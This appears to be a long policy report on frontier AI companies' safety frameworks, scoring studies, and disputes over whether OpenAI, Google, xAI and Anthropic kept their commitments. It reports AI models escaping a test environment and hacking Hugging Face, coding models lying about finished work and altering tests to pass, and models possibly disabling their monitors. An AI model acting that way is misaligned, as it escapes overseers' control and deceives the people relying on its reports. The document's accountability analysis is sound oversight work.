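The White House commitments of 2023 had a similar history. Sixteen companies eventually agreed to eight broad promises, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it.

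A company that scores zero on that rubric may still guard its weights well but not disclose how, partly for good security reasons. The scores show how little outsiders could confirm two years after the first companies signed. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments and verifiable disclosures. Their study cannot show how many companies would have signed if the White House had asked for these at the start.

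### The CONSORT checklist in medicine

Medical journals have much longer experience with fixed reporting requirements. CONSORT is a checklist of what researchers should include when they publish a randomized trial, such as how they assigned patients to treatments. Only some journals endorse it, so researchers can compare those journals with the rest.

In a review for Cochrane, an organization that assembles medical evidence, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Articles in endorsing journals looked more complete on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only five. The largest effect was on allocation concealment, which means preventing the people who enrol patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. Articles in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe it adequately.

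These results favor specific questions, but the evidence has serious limits. Nobody assigned journals at random to endorse the checklist, and very few of the evaluations adjusted for other differences between journals. Better journals may be more likely both to endorse CONSORT and to attract careful authors. Endorsement can also mean as little as a sentence in the instructions to authors, with no editor checking whether they follow it.

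Evidence from medicine is even less helpful for predicting participation. Researchers need to publish in journals to advance their careers, so most will accept a checklist. An AI company that dislikes a voluntary questionnaire can usually ignore it with few consequences.

### Flexible scope and flexible answers

No published study appears to have compared how many companies take part in flexible and strict versions of the same AI reporting scheme. The two HAIP questionnaires are the closest comparison, but the OECD changed the format, the questions and the tracks for different roles at the same time, in a year when another government was recruiting participants.

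The evidence suggests that "flexibility" covers two things with different effects. One is freedom over scope, which lets an organization answer only the questions that apply to its work. This probably increased participation in the first cycle, since consultancies and telecoms operators could report alongside frontier developers. Readers lose little if the form records each organization's role.

The other kind of flexibility lets companies decide what counts as an answer. It made the first reports hard to compare, and there is little evidence that it brought in companies that would otherwise have stayed out. Organizations that had used the form asked for more structure, and most reported again when they got it. A scheme could therefore ask each company to state whether a measure is in place or only planned, which models it covers and when someone last tested it, while letting the company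 skip questions outside its role.

It is much less clear whether companies would accept more burdensome requirements. Stating that a safeguard is in place takes a minute, but publishing its failure rate could embarrass the company or help an attacker. The OECD could test this with little effort by adding a question about test results to the form for a randomly chosen half of new participants and comparing how many in each group finish the form.

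## What the published safety frameworks commit companies to

A company that publishes a safety framework decides which questions to address as well as how to answer them, whereas the OECD sets the questions on its form. Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of these frameworks, scoring those of all twelve companies that had published one after the Seoul summit.

### Twelve companies and 65 criteria

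Stelling and colleagues turned a risk management scheme by Campos and colleagues into 65 criteria in four groups. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show it is near the limit. Risk treatment covers the safeguards and whether they keep working. Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who checks.

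The study scored every company from 0% to 100% on every criterion, 780 scores in all, and published quotations and reasons for each score. One criterion is whether a company has described, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. Meta got 75% because it lists outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind got 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms. Throughout the study, firm promises scored higher than optional ones.

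Each group of criteria counts for a quarter of the overall score. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, followed by the Emirati company G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). xAI got 16%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best-scoring wording on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Highest-scoring company | Median | Score from copying the best wording | Gap between median and best wording |
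|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% | 55 points |
| Risk treatment | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% | 33 points |
| Risk identification | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% | 31 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% | 22 points |

Some commitments were missing from every framework, so companies could not fill every gap by copying one another. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that it had not already listed, although OpenAI's first framework included a dedicated workstream for this. No company stated a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as the largest share of attacks that may get past them. Plans for keeping control of a model that acts against its developer's wishes scored especially low, with a median of 6%.

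### Why governance has the largest gap

Most of the governance practices that Stelling and colleagues looked for appear in at least one framework, but they rarely appear together. G42 has a management committee for AI risk and promises annual external audits of its compliance. OpenAI has a standing group that advises on safety decisions, and a board committee can review those decisions. Anthropic has an executive who oversees its policy, and it promises to protect staff who report breaches. Stelling and colleagues scored each of these practices at 75% or 90%.

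The typical company commits to very little risk oversight. The median score was 0% both for having an executive risk officer and for having a management risk committee. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Companies did better at describing how they decide whether to release a model, with ten scoring at least 50%. But seven scored 10% or less on having someone whose job is to challenge management's decisions.

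Banks and nuclear operators have long used risk committees and internal auditors, so immature science does not explain this gap well, just as it does not for staffing and board approval. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may not have adopted existing governance practices, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

Companies sometimes borrow from one another. In footnotes to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI credits Meta's framework as an influence on its criteria for choosing which risks to track, and notes that its internal reports parallel Anthropic's.

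But the 54% figure probably makes improvement look easier than it is. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five companies that Stelling and colleagues treat as leaders in AI capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). A company with weaker models can easily promise strict controls if it doesn't expect to need them soon. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which earned several of the top governance scores. And because the figure uses the highest of twelve scores on every criterion, it will tend to include scores that graders mistakenly set too high.

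### Limits of the scores

The study measures what companies wrote, so a company that ignored its many promises would still score well, while strong private controls would not save a company with a short framework from a low score. A high score also does not mean that a promised practice is adequate.

The scores also depend on judgement. One researcher made the first assessment of three groups of criteria, another assessed governance, and two more reviewed everything. They discussed their disagreements until few were left. This is a sensible method, but readers still can't tell how closely independent graders would agree, so the one-point difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is too small to mean anything. Other ratings give quite different results. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates AI companies on safety, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, partly because it also counts factors such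 as safety research.

The choice of scoring criteria matters most for the dispute over flexibility. Stelling and colleagues adapted theirs from Campos and colleagues' scheme, which comes from older high-risk industries, and call their version an aspirational benchmark. They deliberately gave optional wording lower scores because, they argue, outsiders can't scrutinize it. Someone who thinks companies should keep their wording open for now would reject that premise, so the low scores can't settle whether open wording makes AI less safe. The scores are good evidence that open wording is very common, and readers can check this in the published quotations without accepting the scores.

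Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks look better suited to helping companies develop their own practices than to letting outsiders hold those companies to account. They leave open which purpose the frameworks should serve.

### The wording at five leading companies

An auditor would need the exact wording rather than a score. The table below compares the five leading companies on six questions. Anthropic's entries describe version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, and earlier versions where marked. OpenAI's come from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI take their wording from the 2025 texts that Stelling and colleagues scored.

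| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind (2025) | Meta (2025) | xAI (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does the company define a threshold? | In words, such as a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | In words, at two levels called High and Critical | In words, such as "substantially accelerating" AI research "from historical rates" | The model would "uniquely enable" a listed threat scenario | For misuse, "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages" |
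| Who decides that a model has reached it? | In the 2025 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group recommends and OpenAI's leadership decides | An "appropriate governance function" | A leadership team | The decision process is vague |
| What triggers a new evaluation? | A Risk Report falls due every three to six months | Any frontier model planned for release, or a significant change to an existing one | Monitoring after release may lead to an updated safety case | Threat-modelling exercises, at no fixed interval, can lead to new tests | xAI watches how people use its released models |
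| What follows if safeguards fall short? | Anthropic may pause but does not pledge to | No release at High; "halt further development" at Critical if no safeguard standard exists | No clear, binding promise to halt | Meta stops development | xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" |
| How can the text change? | Anthropic logs its changes; in the 2025 version, the board approved them | OpenAI revises it and lists the main changes in an appendix | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates | Meta updates it as it learns from models in use | xAI gave no clear reasons for its August 2025 changes |
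| What outside review does the company promise? | Review of some Risk Reports, under narrow conditions | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release "warrants" it and it is feasible | Optional advice on safeguards | Advice from outside experts "where relevant" | xAI "may" show outside testers unredacted publications |

The answers in the table need to be read together. xAI gives the most precise threshold, a number of deaths and a sum of money, but says only that it "may" shut a system down. Meta promises to stop development, but only if its model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which excludes cases where a rival's model already makes the same attack possible. An auditor who looked only at xAI's numbers or Meta's promise to stop would think that company's framework was stricter than it is.

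OpenAI describes its decision process in enough detail for an auditor to follow it step by step:

1. Staff run automated tests before a release, using a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests. They decide in advance which scores would suggest that the model has reached a threshold.
2. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or recommend deeper research, such as a laboratory study.
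3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a report on how the harm could happen, how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains and what the report's own limitations are.
4. The group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

An auditor with access to the records could check that each step happened in the right order. The auditor would find it much harder to say that the group reached the wrong conclusion, because OpenAI bases that conclusion partly on "holistic judgment". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 text clearly better than the previous one but underspecified, objecting that OpenAI mostly doesn't state how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

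OpenAI probably has more specific criteria internally. Its process requires staff to choose, for each safeguard, a way to measure how well it works and a level it must reach. An auditor could ask whether staff set that level before running the tests and whether the safeguard then reached it.

OpenAI has since added another check. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a company blog post from November 2026, states that OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use, and again before public release. It also states that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed with" the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 framework makes that group responsible for assessing safeguards before a release. The difference might only be loose phrasing, but an auditor would need to find out whether the group still reviews every case.

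Anthropic's policy has separate sections on the timing, contents and redaction of its Risk Reports, on choosing outside reviewers, and on the access they get. An auditor could check whether a report came out on time, covered the required subjects and went to outside reviewers when required.

Thresholds still matter under this system. If Anthropic decides that a model is not "highly capable", it can avoid a required outside review, whereas previously that decision might have let it avoid a pause. The company therefore has less reason to understate what a model can do, though it still has some.

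### Optional verbs

A company can keep its discretion simply by writing "may" instead of "will". xAI did this when it revised its framework in August 2025. It had committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency, but in the new version it wrote only that it "may notify" them. It also removed its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. It had written that "the safety case will be updated" as staff tested the model and revised their account of the threats. It now says that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". It also no longer names the three internal councils involved in these decisions, and refers instead to an "appropriate governance function". An auditor could have asked a named council for its minutes, but would now first have to ask the company which body was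 responsible.

Optional wording can be reasonable. OpenAI explains that it releases improved models more often than it used to, so it needs tests that staff can run quickly on every release. It keeps slower work, such as laboratory studies and outside evaluations, for cases that seem to need it. Commissioning an outside study before every small update would be expensive and would probably teach the company little. That reasoning is much less persuasive for xAI's change on emergencies, because notifying the police takes very little time. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker wording in either company's revision.

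An auditor can still report how often a company used an option. OpenAI commits to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, so an auditor could list a year's releases and note which ones outsiders had tested. If OpenAI had released ten models and outsiders had tested none of them, readers would learn that the option meant little in practice, even though OpenAI had broken no commitment. The auditor could also check whether staff considered outside testing at the time or wrote down their reasons only after someone asked.

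### Safeguards to be specified later

A company can also promise strong safeguards without saying what they will be. Google DeepMind sets levels for a kind of reasoning that could help models escape human control, and it wrote in 2025 that it was "actively researching approaches" for models at the highest level. Anthropic's 2025 policy left the safeguards for its next safety level, ASL-4, mostly undefined.

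The usual reason for this flexibility, which Karnofsky gave for early frameworks, is that the science is immature. This reason is most persuasive for loss of control, where researchers still disagree about what would work.

OpenAI had not specified safeguards for the Critical level in 2025 either, but for each of its three kinds of risk, it must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. An auditor could establish when a model reached the level, when OpenAI finished the standard, and what work staff did on the model between those dates. An auditor could not test Google DeepMind's promise to keep researching in a comparable way.

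OpenAI had to apply this part of its framework in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had. At that level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

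The 2025 wording leaves it unclear what should have happened during those three and a half weeks. The framework lets the Safety Advisory Group decide that a model has crossed a threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for more research, but it has no separate rule for a model that might have crossed one. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI had paused many Astra-related projects until they could meet a tougher security standard. An auditor would want to know whether OpenAI thought the framework required that pause or chose it voluntarily, because only a requirement would bind the company next time.

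OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026, it was still rewriting the framework, and its September announcement about Astra linked to the 2025 update. OpenAI had stated only an expectation, so this alone would not be a breach, but it shows how a company can run out of time to write its safeguards in advance.

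Safeguards written late can also be less strict, because by then the company has a valuable model waiting and knows what each safeguard would cost. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring used about 20% extra computing power. OpenAI accepted the extra computing, but a company under more financial pressure might decide that a cheaper safeguard was good enough. An outside reviewer could reduce this temptation by assessing the new standard before the company applied it to the model.

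### Clauses about competitors

Several frameworks let a company take account of what its competitors have already released. These releases can affect whether a model reaches a threshold. Google DeepMind compares its models with "widely available" ones, and Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Competitors' releases can also affect how strong the company's safeguards must be.

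The risk a new model appears to add depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of making a biological weapon with the tools available in 2021, and a competitor's poorly protected model raises that to 4%. A new model that raises the chance to 5% adds four percentage points relative to 2021, but only one relative to the competitor's model. If five companies each add one point in turn, the chance rises from 4% to 9%, although each company can truthfully say that it added very little.

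OpenAI guards against this in its biology threshold by always comparing the model with the tools of 2021. But it is less strict about safeguards. Under a clause on "marginal risk", OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
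- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom by stopping OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer. But if the least careful one has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could in principle weaken its own a great deal. The condition on overall risk should prevent this, provided that OpenAI judges the risk well.

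Under OpenAI's framework, when the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The three conditions apply when OpenAI adjusts the level of safeguards it requires, but the framework does not require public notice when the group weighs baseline risk. A competitor's carelessness could therefore influence a release decision without anyone outside OpenAI finding out.

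Anthropic's old exception for cases where competitors lacked equivalent safeguards was similar. The company reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised that if it used the exception, it would publicly acknowledge the overall danger and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

Anthropic has since revised its policy to account for competitors. The policy now includes separate recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

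The main defence of these clauses, which Stelling and colleagues attribute to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is that a careful developer could otherwise fall behind less careful ones. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge. Blocking a dangerous ability in one more model might also achieve very little if the ability is already freely available elsewhere. But this second argument works only if the other model gives the same help to the same people. Access to a competitor's model may be expensive or limited to a few customers, and the competitor may soon fix its safeguards.

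An auditor could check some of this fairly easily. If OpenAI lowered its required safeguards under the marginal risk clause without announcing it, the company broke the condition on public acknowledgement. The auditor could also ask for evidence that the competitor's model was as capable as OpenAI claimed, and search the Safety Advisory Group's records for decisions that relied on other companies' models. Comparing the two companies' safeguards would be much harder, because an auditor working for OpenAI has no right to inspect its competitor. Google DeepMind's version is harder still to audit, because its 2025 framework allows the company to consider marginal risk when deciding whether to release a model but doesn't specify a method.

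### Where newer documents have overtaken the study

The study is most out of date on Anthropic, because it scored version 2.2 of the company's safety framework, from May 2025. Anthropic got 50% for its commitment to halt if safeguards fell short, one of the four highest scores on that criterion, but it dropped the underlying pledge in February 2026. It also got 100% for specifying how often it would test its models, based on both fixed intervals and increases in computing power. The schedule for Risk Reports has since replaced much of that testing schedule. The study found that only Anthropic had a clear oversight body outside its board. That body has since gained the power to request outside reviews.

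Anthropic also handles revisions more openly than xAI and Google DeepMind did in 2025. Stelling and colleagues cite the February 2026 rewrite as proof that a company can explain a major change in public. Anthropic's version list links to marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0, which made the largest changes. Perhaps Anthropic rewrote so much that a comparison would have been hard to follow.

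OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 and not covered by the study, explains how the company's practices fit the requirements of California and the European Union. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Stelling and colleagues had found that only Google DeepMind covered all four areas they looked for, and OpenAI's new document covers much the same areas. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier, so a reader who checked only that document would misjudge what the company now covers. A new round of scoring should also include the new document's sections on deciding whether a risk is acceptable, consulting outside experts and changing the framework.

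OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic likewise has a separate document for its legal obligations. An auditor therefore has to find out which document contains a promise before checking whether the company kept it, since breaking a voluntary promise may have no legal consequences. In California, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to put the most specific ones in a document the law does not cover.

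The findings on Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe their 2025 wording. All three companies can revise their frameworks at any time, so anyone relying on a particular clause should check the current version. Some of the study's broader findings, especially on governance, may last longer. The companies could close much of the governance gap by adopting commitments their competitors have already written, without waiting for better ways to measure AI risk.

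## Four disputes over whether companies kept their commitments

Few outsiders check whether a company has kept a voluntary safety promise. The Midas Project, a campaign group, tracks changes to companies' safety policies and possible breaches of them. It accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of failing to follow their own frameworks. It also criticized Anthropic for keeping its most detailed promises out of the document that binds it by law.

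Gallagher, who set out all four complaints for the group, says OpenAI and Google evaded their rules, xAI ignored them and Anthropic changed them. Those descriptions assume the companies were at fault. Readers can compare the complaint against OpenAI with the company's own framework and system card, which give a more complicated picture. The complaints against Google and xAI depend mostly on what Gallagher quotes and reports, and this account of the companies' promises deserves some caution because it comes from a critic.

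### OpenAI and long-range autonomy

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work on long tasks by itself. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first launch that the company treated as reaching its High threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI did so as a precaution. It had no definite proof that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the cut-offs on all three of the company's hacking tests.

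OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a table listing the safeguards for each risk threshold. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, these include "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues something its developers did not intend, perhaps by deceiving them or sabotaging their work. The clause covers use by OpenAI's own staff, because a model that is good at hacking might be able to disable the systems that monitor it.

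The safeguards column does not mention long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to complete something like a cyberattack, without a person directing it. The term appears in the risk column, where OpenAI warns that a model that could get past sandboxes and monitoring might, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", leave the company unable to track or limit any other risk.

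The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally. On that reading, any model that is High in cybersecurity needs misalignment safeguards before staff use it on a large scale, and OpenAI did not have them. In Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode says of the criteria, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, came to the same conclusion. AI Lab Watch had also read the clause this way in April 2025, ten months before the dispute began, though with the qualifier "probably".

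OpenAI wrote in a note near the end of the system card that it had "recently realized that the existing wording in our Preparedness Framework is ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this clearer in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

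The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. Its risk column describes two dangers: criminals using the model to carry out more attacks, and the model itself getting past OpenAI's controls. Misalignment safeguards address the second, which OpenAI describes as a danger only in combination with long-range autonomy. A reader could reasonably conclude that a model without that autonomy does not need those safeguards.

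But Appendix C.2, which the clause cites, supports the critics' reading. It lists five claims OpenAI could make to show that its misalignment safeguards are good enough, and one is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. If a lack of autonomy already exempted a model from the requirement, OpenAI would have had little reason to list it as a way of meeting the requirement. The appendix covers several kinds of risk, so this isn't conclusive. Still, the critics' reading is the better one, and under it OpenAI had to make the case for the model's lack of autonomy in a safeguards report before relying on it.

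### Evidence about autonomy

Both readings depend on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had only weak evidence that it did not. OpenAI wrote that it did "not currently have robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy". It had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer.

Other results in the system card suggest that the model had become more autonomous. It completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for the previous Codex model, and OpenAI took this as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed the model making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. But when the security firm Irregular gave it multi-stage attacks to plan and carry out, it solved none of them.

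OpenAI also applied a different burden of proof to each of two abilities. It assumed that the model had High hacking ability because it could not rule that out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* praises the caution about hacking and argues that OpenAI should have treated autonomy the same way. The framework doesn't strictly require this, because it sets no High level for long-range autonomy. But the two abilities overlap so much that it is odd to treat them differently. One way for a model to be High in cybersecurity is to automate attacks from start to finish, and a model that could do so would be close to meeting OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy.

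OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months, but the monitoring flagged problems only after the model had acted. OpenAI conceded that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". If the critics are right about the clause, OpenAI has nearly admitted that it did not comply.

OpenAI's remaining defence would be that its staff did not use the model on a "large scale", a phrase the framework does not define. That would be hard to argue, since Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that the Codex team used early versions of the model to debug its training and manage its deployment.

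OpenAI's internal records could probably have settled most of this. Drafts from early 2025 might show whether the people who wrote the clause meant autonomy to be a condition. The Safety Advisory Group's records could show whether it discussed the clause before staff began using the model or noticed the ambiguity only as the release approached. OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by publishing its interpretation first, as the Midas Project argued it should have.

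OpenAI could have written a clearer clause in one sentence: "If a model is High in cybersecurity, we will have misalignment safeguards in place before more than 100 staff use it, unless a test we have already published shows that it cannot complete an attack without human direction." That wording would have settled the dispute, because OpenAI lacked a robust test and so could not have claimed the exemption.

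### The dispute after the Hugging Face breach

The argument started again in July 2026, after two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, broke out of an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, reports that the models had apparently worked by themselves for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that OpenAI had cited a lack of long-range autonomy in its February defence, and asked, "so where are the safeguards now?"

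The breach shows how soon an exemption can end when it depends on what a model cannot do. A company that relies on such an exemption needs a good test of whether it still applies, and OpenAI had no such test in February. The breach does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy five months earlier, since the later models were more capable.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced stronger monitoring for its next model, Astra. It said it was monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and that an alert would lead its security staff to review and interrupt risky activity. If it works as described, this would fix the main weakness OpenAI had conceded in February. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in mid-August that the company was still preparing the next version of its framework,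 six months after promising to clarify the clause's wording.

The breach also led to a second dispute over wording, about whether the models had reached the Critical threshold, at which the framework requires a halt to development. A model reaches the threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown security flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

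Johnston thought that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold, but he conceded to Nolan that "all severity levels" left room for argument, because the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. His concession affects only half of the definition, since the part about new kinds of attack has no severity requirement. OpenAI could still have argued that Hugging Face was not well defended or that the attack was not new, and the framework has no criteria for judging either point. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the threshold, and said it would publish a technical report after a review.

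### Google and the updated Deep Think

Google's dispute began a week after OpenAI's. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult reasoning problems. According to Gallagher, Google's framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

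The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had also run "additional safety evaluations", and that these showed the model was safe enough to release.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model from the start. If so, the public used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited its predecessor's evaluation. Mowshowitz also complained that Google had released the update without discussing safety.

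The scores are good evidence of a "material increase in performance", though Gallagher's comparison probably overstates the increase. It compares the new Deep Think with Gemini 3 Pro rather than the previous Deep Think, so some of the gap may come from the mode itself and not the new version. ARC-AGI-2 also doesn't measure dangerous abilities, but this matters less because the trigger, as Gallagher quotes it, depends on general performance. A company evaluates a stronger model to find out whether the improvement extends to anything dangerous.

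Google's two answers are hard to reconcile, because if the old evaluations were enough, it is unclear why the company ran more. Perhaps Google thought the framework did not require new tests but ran some anyway, which would be sensible. In that case, Google may have kept its promise even if the public had no way to know, since the clause Gallagher quotes is a promise to evaluate, whereas the Midas Project had asked about publication.

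An auditor could have resolved this quickly with two records. Google's release logs would show which model was running under the Deep Think name on 12 February. The additional safety evaluations should have dates showing whether staff finished them before the launch. The auditor would also need to read the results, because "additional safety evaluations" could mean a full set of tests for weapons and cyberattacks or a quick check that the model still refuses harmful requests.

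Clearer wording would have helped only a little. Even if Google had defined a "material" increase as, say, ten percentage points on any of five named tests, the Midas Project would have been unable to tell which model it was looking at.

### xAI and the 50% limit

xAI's framework had the kind of definite number that the other companies' clauses lacked. Gallagher reports that the version xAI published in August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK.

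MASK tests whether a model's statements match its beliefs, rather than whether they are accurate. Testers first ask neutral questions to establish what the model believes. They then give it a reason to say something else, for example by telling it to act as a spokesperson for a company with something to hide. MASK counts the new answer as a lie if it contradicts the earlier one, so a model that sincerely repeats a common mistake has not lied.

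One week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% on MASK. Nobody seems to have disputed the figure, and it is too far above the 50% limit to be due to chance. xAI answered that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

That view has some merit. MASK tests what a model says in conversation under social pressure, and a programmer who asks a coding model to fix an error rarely applies that kind of pressure. If the limit was meant to protect people who rely on a chatbot for facts, xAI could reasonably have exempted a specialist tool.

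Gallagher replies that the limit was meant to guard against losing control of a model, and that this danger is probably greater when a model acts by itself than when it only talks. Coding models act by themselves, and programmers rely on the models' reports of their work. Mowshowitz quotes a developer who found that GPT-5.3-Codex, like other models, will "lie about finishing work" and change tests so that its code passes. Honesty therefore matters in a coding model, even if MASK is a poor way to measure it. If xAI thought MASK was the wrong test, it could have named a better one before the release.

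The number settled the measurement but not which models the limit covered. xAI could have settled that in advance by adding, "This limit applies to every model we make available outside the company, whatever its purpose. If we exempt a model, we will publish the reason and the name of the person who approved it before release." Gallagher does not mention any exception for coding models in the framework. If there was none, a limit on deploying "a model" most naturally covers every model, and xAI broke it. Drafts and internal emails from before the release could show whether staff had always meant to exempt specialist models or thought of the exemption after seeing the score.

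A later release shows another weakness of the limit. Gallagher writes that Grok 4.1 Thinking had an "honesty rate" of 49%, just below the threshold. The threshold was a maximum rate of lying, so the figure only makes sense as the share of lies. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance could move such a score by about three percentage points in either direction. Although xAI met the limit as written, the model's true rate of lying could easily have been above 50%.

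### Anthropic and the choice of document

The complaint against Anthropic is different because the Midas Project does not claim that the company broke any particular clause. When California passed its law on safety frameworks, Anthropic already had a detailed framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and had endorsed the bill. Shortly before the law took effect in January 2026, the company published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, and Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them.

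A month later, Anthropic could rewrite the voluntary policy and drop its pledge to pause without changing its legal commitments. Gallagher considers this the most important of the four cases because existing laws cannot prevent it. Gallagher thinks an auditor who checked Anthropic against the legal document would probably find that it complied, because the document was easy to comply with.

Gallagher does not report why Anthropic wrote two documents. OpenAI made the same choice in May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework, and explained that its voluntary framework is meant to advance the science and reflect practices that are still changing, so it may define catastrophic risk differently from the law. The voluntary Preparedness Framework covers harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the Frontier Governance Framework, the legal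 document, covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost $1 billion. A company that already has a framework for the worst disasters may well need another document for the smaller ones that the law includes.

But different definitions don't explain why the consequences should also be weaker. OpenAI's two documents describe the most dangerous level of hacking ability in almost the same words.

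| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the top level for hacking | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified strong enough safeguards | OpenAI does not deploy the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
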